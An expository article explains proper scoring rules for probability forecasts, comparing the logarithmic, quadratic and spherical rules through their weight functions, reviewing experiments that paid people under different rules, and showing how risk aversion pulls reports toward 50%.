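# Why different proper scoring rules produce different reported beliefs from the same agent

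## What a proper scoring rule guarantees and what it leaves open

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome that followed into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to judge forecasters, economists use them to pay experimental subjects for stating their expectations, and a few university teachers use them to mark exams. A rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than state the probability they actually hold. The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules are the best known of a very large family. In theory, a forecaster states the same probability under any of them, but in practice people paid under different proper rules, and language models trained on them, can give different probabilities for the same event.

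*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. I. J. Good put forward the logarithmic rule in 1952, John McCarthy stated the general condition for a rule to be proper in 1956, and the spherical rule followed in 1964. In 1971 Leonard Savage built proper scoring rules into the foundations of subjective probability, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Today the forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks its users by Brier's score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic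 rule.

### Belief, report and expected score

An event either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The agent's belief p is the probability it assigns to the event happening, and its report r is the probability it states. The scorer sees r and y but never p.

A scoring rule for such an event consists of two functions: S1(r), the score if the event happens, and S0(r), the score if it does not. An agent that believes p and reports r expects

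p·S1(r) + (1 − p)·S0(r).

The rule is proper if r = p maximizes this sum, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a smaller sum.

The most obvious scoring formula is not proper. Suppose it gives the agent a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. The agent's expected score is then (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which rises with r whenever p is above 0.5, so the best report is 1 whether the agent's belief is 0.51 or 0.99. Bickel (2010) points out in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* that ordinary multiple-choice exams have this defect. Two students who lean 85–15 and 51–49 toward the same answer tick the same box and get the same mark, while two students at 51–49 and 49–51 get opposite marks despite knowing almost exactly the same thing.

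The three standard rules fix this by making the score a nonlinear function of the reported probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) states them for any number of competing answers. For a yes/no event, they reduce to the following.

| Rule | S1(r): event happens | S0(r): event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) |
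| Quadratic | 1 − 2(1 − r)² | 1 − 2r² |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) |

The Brier score is the squared gap (y − r)². It is a loss, so lower is better, and the quadratic reward in the table equals one minus twice the Brier score. (Brier's original version counts both possible outcomes and is twice as large.) With more than two possible answers, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the agent gave to the correct answer, while the other two scores also depend on how it spread the rest.

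### One convex curve behind each rule

Let G(p) stand for the expected score of an agent that reports honestly, so that G(p) = p·S1(p) + (1 − p)·S0(p). Now hold a report r fixed and let the belief vary. The expected score from that report is a straight line in p. It starts at S0(r) when p = 0 and ends at S1(r) when p = 1, so its slope is S1(r) − S0(r). Propriety means that the line never rises above the curve G, since honesty always does at least as well. At p = r the line and the curve meet. Where G is smooth, a line that touches it at a point and nowhere rises above it must be its tangent there, and so

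S1(r) − S0(r) = G′(r).

In words, the gap between the two payments equals the slope of the honest agent's expected score, a result that Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, credit to Savage. A curve that lies above all its tangents is convex, meaning that it bends upward. The construction also runs in reverse. Gneiting and Raftery prove that any strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule through the two formulas

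S1(r) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S0(r) = G(r) − r·G′(r).

There are therefore as many strictly proper rules as there are ways to draw a strictly convex curve.

To see how the score responds to the report, differentiate both formulas. The G′ terms cancel and leave S1′(r) = (1 − r)G″(r) and S0′(r) = −r·G″(r). With the notation w = G″, a single expression covers both cases:

slope of the score in the report = w(r)(y − r).

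In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) derive the same identity with the opposite sign because they write scores as losses. They call w the weight function, and its shape is very different for each of the three rules.

| Rule | G(p) | w(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1 / (p(1 − p)) |
| Quadratic | p² + (1 − p)² | 4, at every p |
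| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) |

The expected slope of the score under the agent's own belief p is w(r)(p − r), where r is the report and w is the rule's weight function. The slope is positive when the report is below the belief, negative when it is above, and zero only when the two are equal, so the rule guarantees only that the expected score is highest at r = p. The weight function determines how steeply the expected score falls as the report moves away from p, but not where the maximum is. If something outside the rule adds a small constant k to the slope, the agent instead chooses the report where w(r)(p − r) + k = 0, which is r = p + k/w(r), and this report depends on the rule's weight function.

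Schlag and colleagues show that an experimenter can run the quadratic rule as a sale of tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. The price climbs steadily from zero, and the agent buys the same small quantity of tickets at each price until it decides to stop. The price at which it stops is its report. An agent that cares only about expected profit stops when the price reaches its belief p. Other proper rules differ only in how many tickets are on sale near each price, and the weight function w gives that number. An agent that believes 0.9 but stops at 0.8 forgoes only the expected profit on the tickets priced between 0.8 and 0.9.

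Adding up the losses over those tickets gives the expected loss from reporting r instead of p, which is the integral of w(t)(p − t) from r to p. For small errors, this is close to ½·w(p)(p − r)², an approximation that Buja and colleagues also give. Under the logarithmic rule, the exact loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report. Bickel uses this divergence to split a student's expected score into a part that depends on how much the student knows and a penalty that depends only on how far the student's answer is from their belief.

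### The three rules on a common scale

Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the rule proper but changes w, so weights are comparable only when the rules share a scale. Matching the rules' best and worst scores is impossible for the logarithmic rule, because its scores have no lower limit. Bickel instead scales each rule so that certainty in the right answer scores 1 and a uniform report (50–50 for a yes/no event) scores 0. He concedes that other scales are possible but finds it hard to justify any that would reward perfect knowledge or complete ignorance differently under different rules.

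| Rule | Multiplier | w at 0.5 | w at 0.9 | Score for certainty in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.443 | 5.8 | 16.0 | −∞ |
| Quadratic | 2 | 8 | 8 | −3 |
| Spherical | 3.414 | 9.7 | 4.6 | −2.4 |

On this scale, moving from a report of 0.5 to a report of 1 raises the score for a correct answer by exactly 1 under each rule, so the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from 0.5 to 1 equals 1 for all three. A rule that is stricter than another near certainty must therefore be more lenient closer to the middle. The spherical rule is the strictest, meaning it has the largest weight, for reports between about 0.32 and 0.68. The logarithmic rule is the strictest below about 0.24 and above about 0.76, and the quadratic rule is the strictest in the narrow bands between these ranges.

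Suppose an agent believes an event has probability 0.9 but reports 0.8. Under the quadratic rule on the common scale, an honest report of 0.9 scores 0.96 if the event happens and −2.24 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.64. A report of 0.8 scores 0.84 or −1.56, for an expected score of 0.60. Understating the belief therefore lowers the expected score by 0.040. The loss is 0.053 under the logarithmic rule and 0.028 under the spherical rule. The small-error approximation gives 0.080 for the logarithmic rule, which is too high because the weight falls from 16.0 at 0.9 to 9.0 at 0.8.

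The order reverses for an agent that believes 0.5 and reports 0.6. The error is again ten percentage points, but it now lowers the agent's expected score by 0.029 under the logarithmic rule, 0.040 under the quadratic and 0.047 under the spherical. No rule is the strictest for every belief, so a claim that one of them "gives stronger incentives" needs to specify a range of beliefs.

These losses are small compared with the scores at stake, so other influences can shift the report. If an outside influence gives the agent with a belief of 0.9 a constant 0.004 points for each percentage point by which r falls, its best report is about 0.87 under the logarithmic rule, 0.85 under the quadratic and 0.83 under the spherical. The same belief and the same influence thus produce reports that differ by up to four percentage points. Real influences are rarely constant, and some grow with the size of the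 possible losses, which the logarithmic rule makes very large, so the best rule cannot be determined from the weight function alone.

### Honest reports and accurate ones

Strict propriety concerns the link between belief and report. An agent can report its belief faithfully and still be badly wrong about the world, so researchers who study forecasts measure accuracy separately, usually as two components.

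Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the mean report and the observed frequency across bins of reports, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher report than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Random reports have an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

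Forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in discrimination, or the reverse. Three imaginary forecasters work in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Anna says 30% every day. Ben says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and rain follows at exactly those rates. Cleo sorts the days just as Ben does but says 80% and 0%. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ben and Cleo discriminate equally well, with an AUC of 0.74 against Anna's 0.5. Their average Brier scores, written as losses, are 0.21 for Anna, 0.17 for Ben and 0.22 for Cleo, whose overconfidence adds more to her loss than her sorting removes. Under the logarithmic rule, her loss would become infinite the first time it rained on one of her 0% days.

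Waghmare and Ziegel write the average loss under any proper rule as miscalibration minus discrimination plus a term for how unpredictable the events are. For Cleo's Brier score, that is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.21. This decomposition helps trace the effects of incentives. If a rule leads an agent to shade every report toward 50% while keeping the reports in the same order, the effect shows up only in calibration, and AUC stays the same.

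The rule determines how much each component counts, so the choice of rule can change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scored ten volunteers on the same 21 questions about world events. The rankings under the Brier and logarithmic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One volunteer who favored extreme probabilities came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score. The forecasts were fixed before they were scored, so this comparison doesn't show whether the rule changes what people report. The sample is also small, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements would remain even with unlimited data, because proper rules are only required to rank the ideal forecast first.

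### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty maximizes the expected score is short, and it rests on conditions that are easy to overlook.

- The agent values the score linearly, so that a gain of two points is worth exactly twice a gain of one. Bickel makes this explicit. Risk aversion breaks the condition, and so does competition: students who fight over a limited number of top grades care about their rank, and Bickel cites a theoretical result that rivalry of this kind pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1. Even a harmless-looking adjustment by the scorer can do damage. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper.
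- The agent has no other stake in the event, and its report does not affect whether the event happens.
- The agent understands what the score rewards. Bickel does not take this for granted with his own students. He has them plot their expected score against their answer in a spreadsheet, so that they find the peak themselves.
- Working out a belief and stating it precisely cost nothing. Strict propriety ensures that honesty is best, by however thin a margin, and an agent with limited effort may not bother with a thin one. Merkle and Steyvers give an extreme case, a strictly proper rule with nearly all its weight around 0.25. Someone who always says 50% and someone who always says 85% earn practically the same score under it.
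- The agent can give any report from 0 to 1. Experimenters who use the logarithmic rule usually cut it off at some lowest score, since nobody can collect an infinite fine, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the truncated rule is no longer strictly proper.

Restricting the available reports can make an agent's best report depend on the scoring rule, even if the agent values the score linearly and makes no mistakes. Suppose it can say only "50%" or "90%". On the common scale, "50%" always earns 0, so the agent should say "90%" when that report has a positive expected score. This requires a belief above 0.73 under the logarithmic rule, 0.70 under the quadratic and 0.68 under the spherical. An agent that believes 0.71 will therefore say "50%" under the logarithmic rule and "90%" under the other two.

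## Experiments that paid people under different rules

Few researchers have directly tested whether the choice of proper rule changes what people report. Schlag and colleagues tabulate 23 experiments that compare ways of eliciting beliefs. Many compare the quadratic rule with unpaid answers, with a corrected version of the quadratic rule, or with the binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Only three compare the logarithmic rule with the quadratic, and only one of those includes the spherical rule. People's reports were closer to 50% under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic in one of these three experiments, further from 50% in another, and not significantly different in the third.

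### Rescoring is not eliciting

Researchers have much more data from scoring one set of forecasts under several rules, but this doesn't show whether people would report different beliefs under each rule. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein did this in 1970 with 30 people who forecast the weather and received quadratic scores as feedback. Bickel calculated that the forecasters' ranking under the quadratic rule had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 with their ranking under the spherical rule. Even so, one forecaster moved 15 places out of 30 when the spherical rule replaced the logarithmic. Bickel repeated the exercise with exams taken by 1,030 Stanford students over five years, in which they assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. For total exam scores, every pair of rules gave a rank correlation of at least 0.99.

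All the Stanford students knew that their answers would be scored with the logarithmic rule. If one of them believed an answer had a 90% probability but wrote 85% to soften the penalty for being wrong, all three calculations use 85%. Under the quadratic rule, the same student might have written 88% or 80%, and rescoring the exam cannot recover that number. Rank correlations, whether high or low, therefore do not show whether the rules elicit the same reports.

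The clearest evidence that people answer differently under different proper rules comes from yes/no forecasts. Yet applying a different rule to the same forecasts of a single yes/no event cannot change how the forecasters rank, because each rule gives the higher score to whoever put the higher probability on what happened.

### Forecasting moves in a recorded game

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, had 48 Princeton students predict the moves of people who had played a game in an earlier experiment. In the game, two players each chose green or red. One did better when the colors matched, and the other did better when they differed. Game theory predicts that both players choose at random, picking green 40% of the time. The students first played ten rounds themselves to learn the game.

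They then watched recordings of seven pairs of players. For each pair they saw the first five rounds and forecast one player's choice in each of the next five, learning the true choice after every forecast. Sixteen students worked under each of three rules, and each made 35 forecasts, so there were 560 forecasts per rule. If r is the probability that a student gave to the color the player then chose, the payments in dollars were

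- logarithmic: 1 + 0.45 ln r
- quadratic: 1 − (1 − r)²
- linear: r.

Under the linear rule, the improper rule from the previous section, the best report is an extreme one. Palfrey and Wang limited reports to between 10% and 90% to keep the logarithmic fines finite, and applied the same limits to the other two rules.

| Probability given to one color | Logarithmic: right / wrong | Quadratic: right / wrong | Linear: right / wrong |
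|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.69 / $0.69 | $0.75 / $0.75 | $0.50 / $0.50 |
| 70% | $0.84 / $0.46 | $0.91 / $0.51 | $0.70 / $0.30 |
| 90% | $0.95 / −$0.04 | $0.99 / $0.19 | $0.90 / $0.10 |

After each answer, students also saw the forecasts of three others and could revise their own. The results below use only the initial forecasts. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Linear |
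|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of reports from 50, in percentage points | 10.2 (1.3) | 16.4 (2.3) | 19.4 (2.6) |
| Share of reports at 10% or 90% | 2.5% | 19.6% | 33.2% |
| Calibration slope | 0.31 (0.22) | 0.30 (0.15) | −0.17 (0.11) |
| Calibration intercept | 34.5 (10.5) | 34.9 (6.5) | 57.0 (5.9) |

Reports under the quadratic rule were on average 60% further from 50% than reports under the logarithmic rule. The gap extended beyond reports at the limits, with about 83% of the logarithmic reports falling between 31% and 70%, compared with 60% of the quadratic ones. The share of students' reports at exactly 50% was around 30% under every rule.

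The linear rule only partly had the effect that theory predicts. A third of the reports under it were at the limits, roughly another third were at 50%, and the remaining third or so were at values in between, which are never the single best answer for someone maximizing expected payment. An earlier experiment, reported in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules* (Nelson and Bessler, 1989), had also produced more extreme forecasts under a linear rule than under a quadratic one. It included only people who had passed a test for linear utility over the range of rewards, meaning that they valued each extra dollar equally. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the prediction of extreme reports assumes linear utility. Both experiments show that people respond to the payment formula, but comparing a proper rule with an improper one cannot show whether two proper rules produce different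 reports.

### Did the two groups hold different beliefs?

The students under the logarithmic rule may have held the same beliefs as those under the quadratic rule but reported them more cautiously, or they may have held more moderate beliefs. Nobody can observe the beliefs, but the calibration of the forecasts is some evidence of which explanation is right. Palfrey and Wang regressed the player's choice (100 for green, 0 for red) on the forecast probability of green. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and worthless forecasts would give a slope of 0 and an intercept of 50.

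The slopes were about 0.3 under both proper rules, so the forecasts carried some information but were far too extreme. When students under the quadratic rule gave one color a 90% chance, the highest allowed, they were right about 59% of the time. Under the linear rule the figure was about 43%, worse than a coin toss. The quadratic group's slope was so low that its members would have earned slightly more by answering 50% every time.

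If the logarithmic group's forecasts had been the quadratic group's forecasts moved toward 50 by the same proportion, the slope would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.48. The measured slope was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with that shift alone and with that shift combined with a difference in the quality of the two groups' beliefs. Palfrey and Wang conclude that neither proper rule produced more accurate or better calibrated forecasts.

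Palfrey and Wang do not settle what caused the gap. They doubt that it was risk aversion, and they consider whether students wanted to avoid losing money. Under the logarithmic rule, a student who reported the highest or lowest number allowed and was wrong lost four cents. No other mistake under any of the rules led to a loss. That could explain why so few students chose those extreme reports under the logarithmic rule, but as Palfrey and Wang point out, it cannot explain why their other reports were also closer to 50.

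The penalties for exaggeration do not explain the gap in the middle of the scale either. A student who believed 60% and reported 70% gave up about one cent in expected payment under both proper rules. The rules differed much only near the ends of the scale, where a report of 90% from the same student cost nine cents under the quadratic rule and 14 cents under the logarithmic rule.

### Limits, groups and chance

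The limits on reports could have hidden part of the difference, since some students under the quadratic rule might have gone beyond 90% if allowed. Palfrey and Wang therefore ran an extra quadratic treatment that accepted any report from 0% to 100%. Reports' mean distance from 50% rose from 16.4 to 23.8 points, close to the 24.0 they calculated for the original players, who had also forecast their opponents' moves under a quadratic rule without limits.

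Palfrey and Wang note that theory predicts a rise, but this one was larger than theory predicts. In theory, lifting the limits should affect only the people who would otherwise stop at them, and it can move each of their reports by at most ten points. Those reports made up 19.6% of the total, so the mean should have risen by no more than two points, to about 18.4, but it rose by more than seven. Either the limits had made students more cautious across the whole scale, or the new group happened to be bolder than the first.

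Both possibilities weaken the main comparison. If limits change how people use the rest of the scale, the measured gap between the rules applies only to experiments with those limits. If the new group was just bolder, two groups under the same rule can differ by about five points for reasons unrelated to the rule. The gap between the logarithmic and quadratic groups was only 6.2 points. Based on the published standard errors, that gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but not extremely unlikely.

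The students were also not fully independent of one another, because they worked in groups of four and each student saw the group's forecasts 35 times. In response, they changed 57% of their forecasts under the logarithmic rule, 37% under the quadratic and 32% under the linear, and the forecasts within a group drew closer together on average. A cautious or bold style could therefore spread through a group and carry over to first forecasts in later rounds. With 16 students per rule, each average comes from only four groups.

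### The scale of the payments

In *Psychological effects of proper scoring rules* (1973), F. A. Jensen and C. R. Peterson made the only comparison of all three standard rules. They told people the probability of an event and let them choose from a list of bets. Each bet paid one amount if the event happened and another if it did not. These two amounts were the scores that a particular report would earn, so people made a report by choosing a bet, without stating a number. Jensen and Peterson also varied the scale of the payments under each rule, which let them separate the effect of the rule's shape from the effect of the payments' size.

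According to Bickel, and to Schlag and colleagues, the shape of the scoring rule made no significant difference, but the size of the payments did. When payments rose and fell more steeply, people's choices implied a lower probability for the most likely outcome. Payments that mixed gains with losses also led people away from the best strategy.

Steeper rules produced larger errors, although their larger penalties alone would have reduced them. In the previous section's formula, r = p + k/w(r), larger payments increase w, so a constant outside influence k should shift the report less. The outside influence must therefore have grown faster than the penalties. Bickel attributes the result to risk aversion, which can have this effect, whereas a constant dislike of effort or a fixed preference for round numbers would not.

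Later work with the quadratic rule supports the same conclusion. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, asked people about dice-based events with known probabilities and varied the payments. According to Schlag and colleagues' summary, reports were closest to the true probabilities when the payments were hypothetical, further away with low payments and furthest with high ones. But answers also varied most when the payments were hypothetical.

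Because payment size matters, any comparison between rules has to fix their relative scale, and no choice is neutral. On the previous section's common scale, moving from 50% to certainty in the right answer adds the same amount under both rules. With Palfrey and Wang's formulas, that move would add 31 cents under the logarithmic rule and 25 cents under the quadratic, so their logarithmic payments were about a quarter larger than they would have been on the common scale. If larger payments push reports toward 50%, as in Jensen and Peterson's experiment, some of Palfrey and Wang's gap may be due to the scale they chose. The scale is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gain or loss from a 70% report was about the same under both rules.

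The same caution applies to Jensen and Peterson's null result. A list of bets works as a report only if people choose the bet with the highest expected payment. In *Relative Variance Preferences in a Choice-Among-Bets Paradigm*, Seghers, Fryback and Goodman (1973) tested this with 12 people at the University of Michigan. Each list held seven bets built to satisfy a proper rule, and a roulette wheel determined the outcome, so everyone knew the odds. Depending on the list, choosing a bet one place away from the best lowered the expected payment by 8 or 16 cents, considerably more than the penalty for a moderate exaggeration in Palfrey and Wang's experiment.

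Only three of the 12 tended to choose the best bet both when they played for real money and when they only ranked the bets. The others' choices fit a preference for a certain spread between the possible win and the possible loss. Their strategies became simpler and more consistent when the money was real, but not more profitable. Schlag and colleagues report that choices were more accurate with hypothetical payoffs. Someone who likes bets with a small spread will pick one whether the odds are 2 to 1 or 11 to 1 against winning, so an experimenter who infers a probability from that choice will be measuring the person's taste in bets. If most participants choose this way, two rules could produce similar choices without either measuring beliefs well.

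### When payments may change the belief itself

The oldest of the three comparisons had the opposite result to Palfrey and Wang's. In the 1960s Ward Edwards's laboratory at the University of Michigan studied how people revise probabilities as evidence arrives. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a task in which a bag holds red and blue poker chips in one of two known proportions, and a person sees some of the chips and judges how likely each proportion is. Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer. If one kind of bag is 70% red and the other 30%, and the two are equally likely at the start, drawing three more red chips than blue makes the mostly red bag 93% likely. People usually gave a much less extreme probability, a pattern that psychologists call conservatism.

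Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, tested whether payoffs reduce conservatism, the tendency to revise probabilities less than Bayes' theorem requires. Payoffs helped to some extent, and people learned more with them than without. Estimates were closest to Bayes' theorem under the logarithmic and linear payoffs, further away under the quadratic payoff, and furthest without payoffs. Since the usual error was to stay too close to 50%, reports were more extreme under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule. The linear payoff, being improper, also led to considerable overestimation.

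Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with Palfrey and Wang. The chips justified confident answers, and people could learn from their scores over many trials. Logarithmic scores have no lower limit, so they give different feedback on confident mistakes than quadratic scores do. The rule may therefore have changed what people believed about the chips as well as how they reported it. Palfrey and Wang's students had much less to learn, since the players they watched chose green 43% of the time in one role and 56% in the other, and confident forecasts were rarely justified.

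The task also affects which rule looks better. Moving reports closer to 50% usually makes them more accurate when the event is nearly a coin toss, but less accurate when there is strong evidence. An experimenter who measures only accuracy could therefore prefer a rule in one task and reject it in another, even if it had the same effect on reports in both. Schlag and colleagues raise a related problem with judging reports against observed frequencies. If people are overconfident, a rule that shades their reports toward 50% will seem accurate because the two errors cancel. They consider experiments least problematic when the experimenter tells people the probability, as Jensen and Peterson did.

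### The weight of the evidence

There is good evidence that people react to how a scoring rule pays them. In two experiments, linear payments led to more extreme forecasts than quadratic ones, and in two others, larger payments changed people's reports. There is only weak evidence that the shape of a proper rule matters by itself. It comes mainly from the 32 students whom Palfrey and Wang paid under the logarithmic and quadratic rules, and neither of the other direct comparisons found the same result. For the spherical rule, Schlag and colleagues' table lists only Jensen and Peterson's null result.

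Comparisons between paid and unpaid forecasts suggest that a scoring rule's effect can be small. In *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, Fischer (1982) asked people to predict the college grades of 40 students and paid some of them by a truncated logarithmic rule. According to Schlag and colleagues, the paid forecasts did not differ significantly from the unpaid ones. They also cite one experiment in which the quadratic rule produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking, and another in which it produced less accurate ones. If paying under a proper rule has no reliable effect compared with not paying, the difference between two proper rules will be hard to detect in small samples.

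A better test would randomly assign people to the three rules, tell them the probabilities, vary the scale of the payments under each rule, and keep participants from seeing one another's answers. If individuals vary as much as in Palfrey and Wang's experiment, the test would also need roughly 90 people under each rule, more than five times as many as theirs had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large.

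## How risk aversion bends reports under each rule

Most people will give up some expected money to avoid a gamble, and under the three standard rules every report except 50% is a gamble. Liu and Saona give an example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). An investor asks an analyst for the probability that a project will succeed and pays 100·(1 − (y − r)²), a version of the quadratic rule. The analyst believes 75%. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. If the analyst dislikes risk enough, they will prefer the certain 75 to the honest report.

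### The odds of the best report

Let u(x) be the utility of a payment x, meaning how much the agent values it. For a risk-averse agent, u rises ever more slowly, so an extra dollar is worth less when the payment is already large. The value of an extra dollar is the slope u′(x). Instead of the expected score, the agent now maximizes

p·u(S1(r)) + (1 − p)·u(S0(r)).

The two payments change with the report at the rates S1′(r) = (1 − r)w(r) and S0′(r) = −r·w(r), where w is the rule's weight function. At the best report, the gain in utility from raising r a little equals the loss:

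p(1 − r)w(r)·u′(S1(r)) = (1 − p)r·w(r)·u′(S0(r)).

The weight function cancels, which leaves

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S1(r))/u′(S0(r)).

The agent's reported odds therefore equal its true odds multiplied by the ratio of its marginal utility of money if the event happens to its marginal utility if it does not. If the report is above 50%, the agent earns more when the event happens, so an extra dollar is worth less to it in that outcome. The ratio is below 1, so the reported odds are lower than the true odds.

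A constant outside influence, like the one in the first section, moves a report less where w is large. A large w does not reduce the effect of risk aversion in this way, because w(r) multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels. The effect depends instead on the gap between the two payments, S1(r) − S0(r). Under a rule that treats both outcomes alike, this gap is the total weight between 50% and r. A rule with a large w near 50% therefore bends reports more, because the gap grows quickly as r moves away from 50%.

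Numbers require a specific utility function. Bickel uses exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/R), where R is the agent's risk tolerance, an amount of money. An agent with a risk tolerance of $100 is roughly indifferent to a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $50. With this function, the ratio of marginal utilities is exp(−(S1 − S0)/R). The gap S1 − S0 equals G′(r), the slope of the honest agent's expected score, so taking logarithms gives

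logit r = logit p − G′(r)/R,

where logit x stands for ln(x/(1 − x)), the log-odds. Multiplying all the payments by b has the same effect as dividing R by b, so larger payments bend reports more, as Jensen and Peterson found.

In the investor's example, an analyst with a risk tolerance of about 43.5 would value the honest report and the certain 75 equally. The formula gives a best report of about 63%, which this analyst values as much as a certain 78.

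### The same belief under three rules

On the common scale, where certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a 50–50 report earns 0, the gaps between the two payments are

- logarithmic: 1.443·logit r
- quadratic: 8r − 4
- spherical: 3.414·(2r − 1)/√(r² + (1 − r)²).

The logarithmic gap is itself a multiple of the log-odds, so the equation can be solved directly:

logit r = logit p / (1 + 1.443/R).

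The logarithmic rule thus shrinks the log-odds of every belief by the same factor. The other two rules have no such closed form, so their best reports have to be found numerically.

Suppose an agent believes 90% and has a risk tolerance of 1, equal to the reward for moving from 50% to certainty in the right answer. The log-odds of 90% are 2.197. Under the logarithmic rule, they shrink by a factor of 0.409 to 0.90, so the agent reports 71.1%. Under the quadratic rule, the report is very close to 68%, because at r = 0.68 the log-odds are 0.754 and the right-hand side of the equation is 2.197 − 1.44 = 0.757. The same method gives 66.5% for the spherical rule.

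| Belief | Risk tolerance R | Logarithmic report | Quadratic report | Spherical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 54.1% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| 75% | 1 | 61.1% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 71.1% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| 99% | 1 | 86.8% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.1% |

Bickel concludes that the logarithmic rule distorts reports least over a wide range of beliefs and does worse than the others only near 0 and 1. Its penalties are unlimited, but they are large only for extreme reports. In the middle of the scale, it has the smallest gap between its two payments. Bickel calculates that this gap stays below the spherical rule's for reports up to 88.5% and below the quadratic rule's for reports up to 90.4%.

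These limits apply to the report, so the range of beliefs for which the logarithmic rule does best depends on the agent's risk aversion. With R = 1, an agent's logarithmic report exceeds 88.5% only if its belief exceeds 99.3%. With R = 10, a belief of 91.2% is enough. The logarithmic rule therefore does best over a narrower range of beliefs when the stakes are low, but the distortions are also much smaller.

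The difference between the rules can still matter for forecasts of rare events. On the common scale, the quadratic rule shifts the log-odds by at most 4/R and the spherical rule by at most 3.4/R, but the shift under the logarithmic rule has no limit. With R = 10, a forecaster who believes that a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing would report more than double that risk, 0.24%, under the logarithmic rule, compared with 0.15% under the quadratic and 0.14% under the spherical.

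### How much the scale and the stakes matter

Bickel notes that his ranking does not hold on every scale. If an experimenter pays the formulas from the first section in dollars without rescaling them, an agent with R = $1 and a belief of 90% reports 75% under the logarithmic rule, 76% under the quadratic and 81% under the spherical. The order reverses because the unscaled spherical formula has a much narrower range of payments. Which rule resists risk aversion better therefore depends on the rules' scales as well as their shapes.

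Bickel puts more weight on how small the distortions are. With R = 10 on the common scale, all three rules shift reported beliefs by less than four percentage points. For a logarithmic rule that pays a constant plus b·ln r, he suggests keeping b below about 0.14R, which holds the distortion of any yes/no forecast under three percentage points. He doubts that people can state their beliefs more precisely than that. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, the limit on b is about $1,400, or about $750 if the question has four possible answers.

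Larger distortions are possible in theory. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Winkler and Murphy in which an agent with a quadratic utility function could report a belief of 90% as 64% under the quadratic rule.

Bickel's reassurance depends on people's actual risk tolerance. If their tolerance is thousands of dollars, risk aversion would have a negligible effect on reports in an experiment with only a few dollars at stake. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people were clearly risk-averse about small gambles. If people treat each gamble in isolation, their effective tolerance may be a few dollars, and risk aversion can greatly distort their reports.

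### A result for every symmetric rule

Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy were the first to work out how utility affects reports. In 1970, they showed that under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, risk-averse forecasters hedge toward 50%, while risk-seeking forecasters move toward 0% or 100%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove the risk-averse result for any strictly proper rule that is smooth, has an upper limit on its payments and treats the two outcomes alike. Unless the agent is certain or believes exactly 50%, its best report lies strictly between its belief and 50%, and a more risk-averse agent reports closer to 50%.

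The odds formula shows why the report never crosses 50%. Suppose an agent that believes 70% reported 40%. It would then earn less if the event happened than if it did not, so the ratio of marginal utilities would be above 1 and its reported odds would be higher than the odds it believes. But 40% means lower odds than 70%, which is a contradiction.

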